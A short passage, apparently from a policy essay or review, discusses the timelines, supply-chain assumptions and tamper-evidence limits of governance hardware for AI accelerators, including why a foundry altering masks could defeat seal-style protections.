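Time is a further constraint. Ansari cites the CNAS estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work had started in December 2026, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The plan relies on a few companies in allied countries continuing to dominate chip manufacture, and Ansari warns that their dominance may last about as long as the work itself. A rival country that can make competitive accelerators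 in its own foundries no longer needs chips whose keys someone else holds.

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can resist every attack by a state. This standard is reasonable for a chip that leaves the factory intact and falls into the wrong hands later. It is less useful against a foundry that alters the masks, because the finished chip can have an unbroken seal around an altered circuit. Inspectors could detect this only by comparing the circuit with the designer's layout or watching the foundry make the chip.
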